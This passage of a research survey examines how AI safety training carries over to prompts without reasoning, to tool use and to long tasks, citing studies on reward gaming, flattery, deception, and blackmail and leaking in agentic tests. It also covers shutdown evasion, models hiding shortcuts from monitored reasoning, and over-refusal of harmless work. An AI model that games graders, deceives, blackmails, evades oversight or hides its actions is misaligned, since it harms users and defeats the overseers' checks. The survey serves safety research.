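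Answer length may also matter. In a comparison of three student sizes, the larger students were harmed more and also wrote longer answers. Wang and colleagues conjecture that small differences between the prompted and unprompted versions build up over a longer answer, but they have not tested this.

### Training under a more permissive prompt

Recontextualization replaces the prompt for training instead of removing it, as context distillation does. It is meant for reinforcement learning with a flawed reward. Suppose an accounts assistant is rewarded for the number of invoices paid by the end of the day, so it can earn more reward by skipping approvals. The developer samples answers under an instruction never to bypass an approval and scores them as usual. In the training step, the developer replaces that instruction with one to do whatever gets the invoices paid. This trains the model to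 respect approvals even when the prompt allows it to skip them.

In one test of recontextualization, GPT-4.1-mini answered requests that revealed how a crude grader would score the answer, for instance by counting keywords. The model was then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring of 50 sampled answers to each request. Ordinary training made it game the grader more, but with recontextualization it gamed the grader less than it had before training.

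The two prompts had to differ. Using the same prompt for both steps increased gaming, even when that prompt discouraged it. It was worse still to sample answers under a prompt that encouraged gaming and then train without that prompt. The resulting model gamed its tests even when the labels were perfect. Ordinary context distillation could have the same problem if the long prompt has a side effect that the developer's filter misses.

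Another experiment rewarded Qwen3-8B-Base for both good answers and flattery. Recontextualization preserved answer quality and reduced flattery, but it made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. The model scored about 55.5%, compared with 57.6% after ordinary training and 60.1% before training. One likely reason is that the model repeatedly trains on answers that disregard what the prompt asked for. Models trained this way are also harder to push into misbehaving on request, which is usually welcome but can hamper debugging.

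Results from a third setting, where the reward came from a lie detector, need more caution. When the detector missed 30% of lies, recontextualization led to less deception than ordinary training. But the method's developers later found that random prompts worked about as well, because of a side effect in how the algorithm handled the mismatch between generation and training prompts. When the detector missed only 5% of lies, ordinary training did slightly better. It reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization reduced it to 6.0%. Ordinary training also earned more of the true reward, so there is little reason to use recontextualization when the reward is sound.

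The prompts in these experiments differed by a sentence or two. The experiments show that a model can carry good conduct over from one prompt to a less favourable one, but they don't test a long set of principles or a long task.

### Behaviour that stays with its prompt

Inoculation prompting also trains the model with an instruction to behave badly, but it starts from a fixed set of flawed examples instead of sampling better ones. If the examples are useful but flattering, the developer adds an instruction to flatter the user during training. Because the instruction accounts for the flattery, training puts less pressure on the model to become flattering in general. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

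Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting can come from an effect that also suppresses traits the researchers want to keep. Researchers later repeated the method in seven settings, mostly on Qwen2.5 models. In one, the training answers were in French, which they wanted to keep, and in capital letters, which they did not. They trained the model with a single fixed instruction to use capitals. When they removed the instruction, the capitals disappeared as intended, but so did nearly all of the French, because the model had learned to do both when it saw the instruction.

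Instructions unrelated to the behaviour could have the same effect. Training with prompts such as a fact about bismuth partly or fully suppressed some traits once the prompts were removed. In several settings, training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" was enough to produce the effect. But when the training data consisted of mathematics problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more widely.

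Rewording the instruction in thousands of ways brought back most of the French, since no single wording could serve as a cue. Rewording also brought back more of the unwanted behaviour in most of the other settings. The researchers conclude that some of the apparent success of inoculation prompting comes from the change of prompt between training and testing, though they could not determine how much.

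Dubiński and colleagues showed that bad behaviour can stay tied to cues from its training data. These experiments show the same for traits that the trainer wants to keep. Speaking French is not a value, but if a developer trains honesty on elaborate examples that all open with the same long system prompt, the honesty may likewise be weaker in a chat with no system prompt.

Context distillation avoids tying the behaviour to the long prompt, because the prompt is absent during training. But it can still tie the behaviour to whatever the bare requests have in common. Even the markers that separate the system prompt from the user's message can act as a cue. The training data should include the invoice question both on its own and under a variety of ordinary system prompts, and the test should include some system prompts that were not in the training data.

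## Training with reasoning and answering without it

Context distillation trains a model to answer as it would with a long prompt, but without the prompt. A developer can also keep the reasoning that connects the prompt to the answer, and train the model to write both the reasoning and the answer. The request and the answer may then be short, with a long reasoning trace between them. Many people will later run the model with thinking off to save time or money, so the developer needs to know how much of the good conduct remains without the trace.

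### Deliberative alignment

Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). Reasoning models give safer answers when they have the relevant policies in the prompt, but a full set of policies slows down every request, and the model may overlook the one that applies. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe how the method trains the policies into the model instead:

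1. Collect harmful and harmless requests and label each with a category, such as fraud.
2. Give a reasoning model each request together with the policy for its category, and sample a reasoning trace and an answer.
3. Score the results with a reward model and discard the bad ones.
4. Delete the policy, and fine-tune a model on the request, trace and answer.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, again using a reward model.

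In the payment example, the trace might note that the user wants to skip a second approval, recall that the policy allows this only with a waiver, and find no waiver in the request. The answer then declines in a sentence or two. For a request x, a trace z and an answer y, the fine-tuning step minimises

L = −log π(z | x) − log π(y | x, z)

The first term trains the model to reason in this way, and the second trains it to give the right answer after such reasoning. With thinking off, the model answers from π(y | x, ∅), where ∅ is an empty trace. The loss has no term for that case, so any improvement there has to come indirectly, through the weights that both modes share.

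A model's earlier behavior can also persist after the training. Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned six models on traces from several reasoning models, then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a single answer had been unsafe, most of the eight samples were safe, so the models could answer safely but did not do so reliably. The unsafe answers still tended to contain reasoning.

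Token by token, the trained model's predictions also differed less from the original model's on unsafe answers than on safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang used a related measure to choose, from each set of eight answers, the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. This reduced unsafe answers by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, though it somewhat lowered performance in mathematics and general knowledge, and it still helped after reinforcement learning. If the original model's disposition persists alongside the new one, removing the reasoning trace might bring it back.

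### How SIGMA makes its examples

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained with reasoning and then answers without it. They trained Qwen 3.6-27B using SIGMA, a method that builds on deliberative alignment. The same model wrote the tasks and the answers and did the grading.

The model started from 12 domains, such as medicine and engineering, and three sources of trouble: a user with bad intentions, planted instructions in material the model reads, and a temptation for the model to evade oversight or protect its goals. It wrote 935 short scenarios and then, working as an agent, turned them into pairs of prompts that differ in one decisive fact. For example, the finance director might waive the second approval in one prompt, while someone without the authority to do so waives it in the other.

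The agent also wrote grading criteria and sample answers for each prompt. A pair passed only if it met three conditions:

- The good sample answers satisfied the criteria and the bad ones did not.
- Neither the criteria nor the good answers contradicted the model spec.
- The untrained model failed at least one of the two prompts when it tried them.

When a pair failed the checks, the agent received feedback and revised it. The process produced 14,274 prompts. Skipping the checks and revisions raised the misalignment rate of the version trained with reinforcement learning from 9.0% to 20.3%.

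For the supervised version, the model answered the prompts with the spec in its context. It was told to quote the relevant clauses in its reasoning and to keep its reply as short as possible. The resulting single-turn chats have long reasoning traces and much shorter answers.

SIGMA's supervised version lowered the average rate of misaligned behavior in the agentic misalignment test from 79.1% to 3.8%. A plain version of deliberative alignment, using the same model and spec, lowered it to 11.6%. The plain version used simpler prompts and sampled only one answer to each, so the difference reflects the combined effect of SIGMA's better tasks and its selection of answers.

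### Turning the trace off

Zhang and colleagues then ran the untrained and trained models again with thinking off:

| Model | Thinking | Agentic misalignment | Harmful jobs | Harmless jobs | Power-seeking | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | on | 79.1 | 22.6 | 76.6 | 56.6 | 84.2 |
| Untrained | off | 84.0 | 22.4 | 77.9 | 17.1 | 70.5 |
| Supervised | on | 3.8 | 14.8 | 76.7 | 19.7 | 86.3 |
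| Supervised | off | 38.4 | 9.5 | 66.4 | 6.6 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | on | 9.0 | 14.9 | 76.9 | 28.9 | 85.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | off | 32.5 | 12.3 | 75.1 | 3.9 | 71.1 |

The first column of results is the percentage of runs in which the model took a harmful action, averaged over the blackmail, leaking and murder scenarios. The next two are scores out of 100 for how fully the model carried out harmful and harmless tasks in AgentHarm. Power-seeking is the percentage of 76 single-turn scenarios in which the model pursued a goal such as evading shutdown. Truthfulness is the percentage of questions on which the model's final answer was correct after the user challenged its first answer.

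With each mode measured against its own baseline, the retained share for agentic misalignment in the supervised version is

(84.0 − 38.4) / (79.1 − 3.8) = 45.6 / 75.3 ≈ 0.61

For the version trained with reinforcement learning, the ratio is 51.5 / 70.1, or about 0.73, so most of the improvement carries over to answers without a reasoning trace. But the remaining risk is large, because turning thinking off makes the supervised model ten times as likely to take a harmful action.

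The untrained model behaved almost as badly with thinking on as with it off. After supervised training, it did nearly 35 points better with thinking on. The training seems to have improved its behavior in both modes and taught it to use its reasoning to avoid harm.

The average hides large differences between the scenarios. With thinking off, the rates of harmful action and the retained shares were:

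| Scenario | Untrained | Supervised | Retained share | Reinforcement learning | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 84.0% | 47.0% | 0.44 | 47.3% | 0.56 |
| Leaking | 89.7% | 24.3% | 0.89 | 19.3% | 0.96 |
| Murder | 78.3% | 44.0% | 0.49 | 31.0% | 0.66 |

Nearly all the improvement on leaking remained, while the supervised version lost more than half of its improvement on blackmail. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that "don't pass on confidential files" is a familiar rule that a model can apply without much reasoning.

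On AgentHarm, where the user asks for the harmful job outright, the results look better only if harmless jobs are ignored. Turning thinking off lowered the supervised model's score on harmful jobs from 14.8 to 9.5, but also lowered its score on harmless jobs from 76.7 to 66.4. The model may have refused more of the harmless jobs or done them less well, and the score does not separate the two. The untrained model's score on harmless jobs hardly changed, and the version trained with reinforcement learning lost less than two points. The retained share of 1.65 is based on harmful jobs alone, so it does not show that the training carried over perfectly.

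AgentHarm also has a combined score for avoiding harmful jobs and completing harmless ones. With thinking off, the supervised model scored slightly lower than the untrained one (76.6 compared with 77.7), although the difference is well within the margin of error. With thinking on, the trained models refused at most 1.6% of short harmless requests. A developer who expects people to turn thinking off needs to test for these refusals with thinking off too.

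The other two columns provide less evidence about carry-over. Power-seeking fell sharply in the untrained model when thinking was off, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to more refusals. Training could therefore improve the result in only 13 of the 76 scenarios. The supervised version reduced that number to 5 and the other version to 3. On truthfulness, training changed scores by about two points at most in either mode, while turning thinking off lowered every model's score by about 14 points.

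The ranking of the two trained versions also reversed, with reinforcement learning giving worse results than supervised training on agentic misalignment when thinking was on and better results when it was off. The way each version reasons may explain this. The supervised version recites clauses of the spec in its traces, which it cannot do without a trace. In one example Zhang and colleagues examined, the reinforcement learning version reached the same safe conclusion without mentioning the spec. They suggest that it had learned the behaviour but not the habit of citing the spec. But they trained each version only once, and sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way on each retained share.

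Even with thinking off, the model read a long email history and had plenty of room to reason in its answer, which could run to 8,192 tokens. The retained shares could therefore be lower for one-line replies.

### How much reasoning the examples need

SIGMA's traces are long, and a developer might hope that training on shorter ones would make a model depend less on long reasoning. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tsinghua University, compared several kinds of trace on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set had 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones. The responses to harmless requests included full-length traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

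The long traces also came from DeepSeek-R1, either with its default prompt or with instructions to refuse harmful requests firmly. GPT-4o wrote the short traces, as well as template traces that go through a checklist of eight kinds of harm. In the last set, every example had an empty trace and the same one-sentence refusal. The table averages the results over the four models.

| Traces in the safety examples | Average length of an example (tokens) | Attack success | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
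|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | none | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8 |
| Long, default prompt | 566 | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0 |
| Long, firmer prompt | 397 | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7 |
| Short | 155 | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7 |
| Template | 176 | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1 |
| Empty | 17 | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0 |

Attack success is the share of harmful test questions that got an unsafe answer. Some of the questions were reworded to get past a model's safeguards. The reasoning score is the average score on two mathematics tests and one coding test.

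Short traces worked about as well as the better long ones, with similar over-refusal and no extra loss of reasoning ability. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that in all three successful kinds of trace, the model analyses the request, checks it against policy and decides how to respond. The long traces mostly add more guesses about the user's motives, such as idle curiosity, which rarely change the decision.

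The content of the traces mattered more than their length. The longest ones, from the default prompt, gave the weakest protection of any set with traces. In many of them, the model rejected the harmful part of a request and then considered complying with the harmless parts, such as a persona or an output format. In the payment example, the model would rule out forging an approval but still consider writing the covering note.

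These hesitant traces contain nothing harmful, so a safety filter did not catch them. Their share of the data doubled after filtering, from 33% to 66%, because the filter removed other kinds of faulty traces. For the 7-billion-parameter model, removing all the other kinds of faulty traces brought no improvement, but removing the hesitant ones as well lowered attack success from 45% to 21%.

Leaving the trace empty gave erratic results:

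| Model | Attack success before training | Attack success after training on empty traces | Reasoning score before | Reasoning score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% | 63.3% | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 34.7% | 47.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 1.3% | 80.0 | 66.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0% | 26.7% | 73.5 | 54.4 |

One model became very safe, while another did not improve. The damage to reasoning also varied between models. Qwen3-14B's coding score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, but its mathematics performance changed little. The 32-billion-parameter model kept its coding score, but its accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 92.2% to 52.2%.

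This is evidence about the reverse direction, from training on short responses to use with long reasoning, because the trained models could reason during the test. When a model recognised a request as harmful, it left the trace empty and refused, as in training. When it didn't, it could write an ordinary trace and then an unsafe answer, so the refusal behaviour learned with empty traces had not carried over to responses with reasoning.

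Different models wrote the long and short traces, which weakens the comparison of trace lengths. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the long traces instead of DeepSeek-R1, attack success in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 6.7% to 14.7%. Switching the short traces from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same effect. Which model wrote the traces therefore mattered more than the difference in length. Every training set also contained the 100 long traces for harmless requests, so even the "short" models were trained on some long reasoning. Without those 100 examples, over-refusal was as high as 54.7%.

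Training on a larger dataset without traces can work much more reliably, though it still has drawbacks. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models on two versions of a 40,000-example dataset. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in one version, which had no traces, and a larger reasoning model wrote both the traces and the answers in the other.

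| Model | Training | Safe answers to harmful requests | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | none | 36.4% | 39.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | without traces | 95.2% | 14.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | with traces | 53.4% | 39.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | none | 46.6% | 40.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | without traces | 98.1% | 17.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | with traces | 62.3% | 40.5% |

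The 7-billion-parameter model was no safer after training on 1,000 copies of one stock refusal, but it became very safe after training on 40,000 varied answers. The number and variety of answers both changed, so comparing the two studies can't show which was responsible. In both studies, training a reasoning model without traces risked harming its coding or mathematics. The traces that Jiang and colleagues used preserved the coding score but brought a much smaller gain in safety, much like DeepSeek-R1's traces from its default prompt.

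### When a refusal is settled

If models learn to refuse as well from short traces as from long ones, the trace may contribute little to the decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, a June 2026 study from Princeton, examines this in four open reasoning models with up to 20 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model thousands of harmful and harmless prompts, recorded its internal state at the first token of the trace, and trained a linear classifier to predict from that state whether the model would refuse.

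Given one prompt that a model later refused and one that it later answered, the classifier scored the refused prompt higher 84% to 95% of the time across the four models. A similar classifier given only the first word of the trace did little better than chance, so the information was in the model's internal state, not in the text. It appeared near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

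Being able to predict an outcome early doesn't prove that the reasoning is idle. Many prompts are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, and anyone could guess the result. The researchers therefore also cut traces off after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, as well as at the end, and sampled eight final answers from each point. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure of how open the outcome remains is the average of

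4q(1 − q)

which is 1 when refusal is a coin toss and 0 when every answer agrees. After only a fifth of the trace, the value was already below 0.2 for all four models. If every trace were equally settled, that would mean about 19 answers in 20 agreeing.

The later text still often looks like deliberation. Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched from sentences that leaned towards refusing to sentences that leaned towards helping, or the reverse. When the researchers sampled 100 answers before and after each switch, 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the outcome. The rest nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation happens but is rare.

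Training a model on its own safety traces, as *ThinkSafe* does, left the first token as predictive as before and made influential changes of direction even rarer. Training on other models' traces made the first token less predictive but did not make influential changes of direction more common.

Turning thinking on or off changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of the prompts. Thinking made three of the four models more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth more likely to refuse both. None of the four got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

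Results for other models are mixed. Jiang and colleagues forced six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to start with an empty reasoning trace, without any further training. The share of safe answers to plainly harmful requests rose from 19–55% to at least 95%. Forcing the same models to think longer also helped, but less. The tests contained only harmful requests, so some of the gain may be over-refusal. *SafeRBench* found that thinking helped only the mid-sized Qwen3 models. It attributes the largest model's result to an eagerness to help, which led the model to treat malicious aims as reasonable premises.

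### Why the first few tokens matter

The Princeton results extend a 2024 finding about models without reasoning traces. Qi and colleagues reported that safety fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of these models' answers. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on how a model learns from a refusal.

Suppose a training answer reads "I can't help with that, because it would bypass a control". Before training, the model may give "I can't" a low probability as a reply to this request. But it can already continue a refusal, so it gives the words that follow a high probability once "I can't" is in place. At each token, training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the opening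 tokens receive most of the training.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for when the later tokens are nearly certain. Real text is less predictable. In two Llama models, the average probability of the next token rose steeply after the opening and then levelled off at around 0.5, so the model still learns something from the later tokens. The proof also covers only the start of training, before the weights have changed.

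Fu and colleagues found that a safety prompt acted mainly on the first ten tokens of a response, which fits the same account. In a model that reasons first, the opening tokens belong to the trace. If the same mechanism applies there, training on safety traces would mostly teach the model how to begin them, and the rest would follow from the opening. That would explain why training on short traces can teach refusal as well as training on long ones, and why the outcome seldom changes after the first fifth of the trace.

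### Refusing a request and resisting a temptation

The Princeton study suggests that a reasoning trace adds little to a model's decisions, while the agentic misalignment results for SIGMA suggest that it adds a lot. Both may be right because they measure different things. In the Princeton study, the model has to recognise whether a request is harmful. In the blackmail scenario, the model has to notice that its own plan would hurt someone and then give the plan up.

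SIGMA's results show the same split within one model. On AgentHarm, where the harm is in the request, neither trained version did more harm with thinking off than with it on. In the email scenarios, turning thinking off raised the rate of harmful actions by 35 percentage points in the supervised version and by 24 in the other.

Part of the AgentHarm result could arise because the trained models refuse more requests in general when thinking is off. This is plausible for the supervised version, which also completed fewer harmless jobs in that mode. It is less plausible for the version trained with reinforcement learning, whose score on harmless jobs barely fell. The untrained model's AgentHarm scores also hardly changed between the two modes.

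The studies also differ in ways unrelated to requests and temptations. The Princeton researchers tested smaller models and looked only at refusal, not at deception or longer conversations. SIGMA also trained its model specifically to reason about a spec. Thinking hardly helped the untrained Qwen 3.6 in the email scenarios, so a model without such training might depend little on its trace there too.

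A model can learn to resist temptation without long reasoning traces in its training data. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on documents and then on chats without traces worked better than training only on chats with traces. The dependence on traces seen in SIGMA may therefore come from its training method rather than from the task.

Applying the Princeton method to the blackmail scenario could settle much of this. The tester would cut the trained model's traces at each fifth of their length, sample several continuations from each point, and count how many end in blackmail. If the count hardly changes after the first fifth, the early tokens matter most in temptations too, and a much shorter trace might be enough. If the count keeps falling, the later reasoning also helps prevent blackmail, and a developer cannot expect the same conduct with thinking turned off.

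A test made up only of harmful requests can give false reassurance. On such a test, the SIGMA models would seem to do just as well with thinking off. For the accounts assistant, the thinking-off test should include a user who asks it to skip an approval, and a day when nobody asks but skipping one is the only way to meet its payment target.

### Penalising the reasoning itself

Grading a model's reasoning traces as well as its answers can make the traces less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the traces alone would have overestimated how much the model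 had improved. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

SIGMA's reinforcement learning avoids direct pressure of this kind because its grader never sees the trace. The supervised version trains on the content of traces, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether this makes the traces less useful for spotting misconduct. The accounts assistant might learn to write good reasoning about needing a second approval and still send the money without one, so a tester has to check the payment record as well as the reasoning.

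## Training on short chats and acting in long tasks

Until recently, most safety data consisted of short chats. An AI assistant that handles accounts would probably have learned from these chats to refuse improper requests, but at work it has to behave well with a payment tool and a day's worth of messages in its context. Anthropic found that safety training on chats can fail to carry over to such tasks. Its Claude 4 models, trained for safety almost entirely on chats without tools, resorted to blackmail and sabotage in the agentic misalignment test.

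### Three explanations for Claude 4

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misconduct. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other skills might have had harmful side effects. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in an agentic dilemma the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They now think the gap was largely responsible.

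Part of their case is that filling the gap worked. In the difficult-advice experiment, better safety data greatly reduced the misconduct. Training on documents first, with the later stages unchanged, also greatly reduced it. But a remedy can work without addressing the original cause, so these results don't rule out the other two explanations.

Their reinforcement learning experiment is a better test. Alignment improved during training in every version of a small Claude model, including the one that had seen no constitution documents. If the safety training had been rewarding misconduct, more of it should have made the model worse. However, the researchers trained the models only on tasks that target harmlessness, so the experiment is good evidence against the first explanation but weak evidence against the second, which concerns training in areas such as coding.

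Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under names other than Claude, which is another clue that training after pretraining did not teach the misconduct. If it had, one would expect the misconduct to be strongest in the Claude character, which that training shaped. However, the model's misalignment rate as Claude was still quite high.

Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can become detached from the character that received the safety training. Models trained on constitution documents also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference. The name might also work as a simple cue, like the prompts that triggered conditional misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. Either way, the safety training could be less effective when a business gives the accounts assistant its own name,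 so the developer should test the assistant under several names.

### Adding tools that the model never uses

If safety training covers only chats, a developer can try making the chats look more like agentic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4, then reinforcement learning on several mixes of safety tasks. In the ordinary tasks, a user sends a harmful request or tries to get past the model's safeguards, and the system prompt is minimal or absent.

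To alter the tasks, the researchers left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described situations that supposedly made it acceptable to help. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model was always talking to a person, so the tasks were still chats. In the payment example, the user would still ask how to avoid the second approval, but the prompt would also define a tool for booking meeting rooms.

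Mixing the altered tasks with the ordinary ones made the model improve faster on the honeypot tests. The paper's introduction describes misalignment as "substantially reduced", while its results section describes the improvement as small but significant. The second description is safer to rely on because it refers directly to the measured training curves.

The model can't have improved by practising with tools, because it never needed to use any. This suggests that some of the original failure came from the mere presence of unfamiliar material in the prompt. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could explain the improvement. System prompts that argue for helping with a harmful request may teach a model to resist pressure from its instructions, which would also help in honeypot tests that give the model a strong goal.

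### How tool definitions weaken refusals

Studies of finished models give more reason to suspect that access to tools weakens refusals. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found that models that refused harmful instructions as chatbots did not reliably refuse them when they could operate a web browser. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models refused prompts in text-only settings but committed many more violations on the same prompts once they could run tools.

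An agent's prompt is usually longer than a chat prompt because it adds a role, instructions for using tools, and definitions of the tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of these differences separately. It used 400 harmful requests and a harmless version of each, which a Claude model wrote with as few changes as possible. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in a chat but 3% of the same requests with a full agent prompt.

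To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Pan and colleagues measured a signal inside the model that is associated with refusal. They recorded the model's internal state, h, at the last token of each chat prompt and calculated

r = mean h for harmful requests − mean h for harmless requests

They then scored new requests by how far their internal state pointed in the direction of r:

s = h · r / ‖r‖

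The table shows the probability that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one as the researchers add parts of the agent prompt one by one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With a role added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| With tool-use instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
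| With tool definitions added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chat padded to the length of the full agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The tool definitions had the largest effect in every model, and length alone had a small effect. Pan and colleagues report an average drop of 0.136, but they measure it from the plain chat, so it includes the effect of the instructions. The definitions alone account for about 0.10.

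The format of the definitions mattered more than their meaning. Developers normally write them in JSON, a structured format with brackets and labelled fields. Rewriting them as plain text brought the values back to 0.885, 0.845 and 0.898, close to their levels before the definitions were added. Keeping the JSON but replacing the meaningful words with invented ones helped much less.

Pan and colleagues suggest that this format appears so often in tool-use training that it becomes a cue for models to act. If so, Anthropic's unused tool definitions may have helped by pairing the format with refusals. A developer could test this by adding the definitions to safety chats as JSON in one training run and as plain text in another.

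The internal scores probably exaggerate the damage, because r comes from chat prompts. When the researchers recalculated r from agent prompts, Llama's value was 0.834, so the model could still distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones. But the format also affected behaviour. One safeguard first judged each request with the tools described in plain text. It raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% and worked better than the same check with the original format.

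Restoring the refusal signal does not fully solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues used matched chat and tool prompts, and when they reset a similar signal to its level in the matching chat, between 13% and 90% of the unsafe tool calls disappeared, depending on the model. Most of the improvement came from models making no call rather than a safer one.

Safety reminders in the system prompt also gave uneven results. They reduced the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 cases in which a model given such reminders still made the forbidden call while refusing in words.

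### From written refusals to tool calls

Those experiments tested finished models. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) instead fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. None of the examples contained a tool call.

They then gave the models 296 other harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching the page. In three models, the training greatly reduced how often they fetched a page for a harmful purpose:

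| Model | Rate before training | Reduction after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 19.6 points |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 54.8 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 61.5 points |

These models still fetched the page 95% to 99% of the time when asked only to summarise it, so they had not simply stopped using the tool. Training on short written refusals can therefore carry over to decisions about using a tool, though much unsafe behaviour remained.

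The other four models did not give a clear result. Llama-3.2-3B fetched fewer pages for harmless requests too, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped fetching pages for those requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call markers. Each model had only one training run, and all the runs used the same settings. Calculating a retained share would also require knowing how much the training improved written refusals.

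The experiment tested tool use but not long tasks, because each prompt was short and the model had only one read-only tool. For the accounts assistant, the closest equivalent to what was tested is deciding whether to look up a supplier's bank details in response to a suspicious request. Sending the money would be a separate decision, possibly many steps later.

Measurements taken before this training show why testers have to check both tool calls and text. Across the seven models, 33.6% of harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but when it didn't fetch the page, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time.

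### Padding an agent's context

Hadeliya and colleagues tested the effect of length, with the tools unchanged, by padding AgentHarm tasks with irrelevant text. They used the easiest version of the benchmark, which tells the agent step by step what to do, so that a lack of skill would be less likely to affect the results. The table shows the results for random padding placed after the task.

| Model | Padding (tokens) | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
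|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200,000 | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from about 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 200,000 | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Near its limit of 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 150,000 | Very high throughout | Stable up to 10,000, not tested further |

The two figures for Grok 4 Fast differ because the paper's abstract and results section disagree. Grok's refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens, but its ability did not decline severely until between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. At least some of the early fall in refusals therefore happened while the model could still do the tasks, which makes it more plausible that its safety behaviour really weakened.

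GPT-4.1-nano at first refused more as its abilities declined, but it refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, even though its abilities had declined further. Developers therefore can't assume that a trend in refusals will continue at greater lengths. GPT-5 is the most encouraging case because it refused nearly all harmful tasks at every length, but it may also refuse harmless ones, and the researchers tested harmless tasks only at short lengths.

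At longer lengths, a larger share of Grok 4 Fast's refusals also came after it had already called at least one tool. A refusal at that point can come after the harm. The accounts assistant might send half of a split payment before declining to send the rest, and a tester who counted only its final answer would record a success.

The researchers also varied the position of the padding for two models, and both lost ability more slowly when it came before the task than when it came after. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a related effect in models that read images. As tool results accumulate, the original harmful request becomes less prominent, and the model concentrates on reporting what the tools found. Repeating the request and image before the final answer restored some refusals. This suggests that the distance between a request and the resulting action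 may matter, as well as the total length.

However, random tokens imitate a long work task poorly. They lack the instructions, habits and earlier decisions that forty messages about invoices would contain, all of which could influence the model.

### When a conversation runs long

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not describe the length of its training examples, so its account of this problem in use does not measure how well training on short examples carries over to long conversations.

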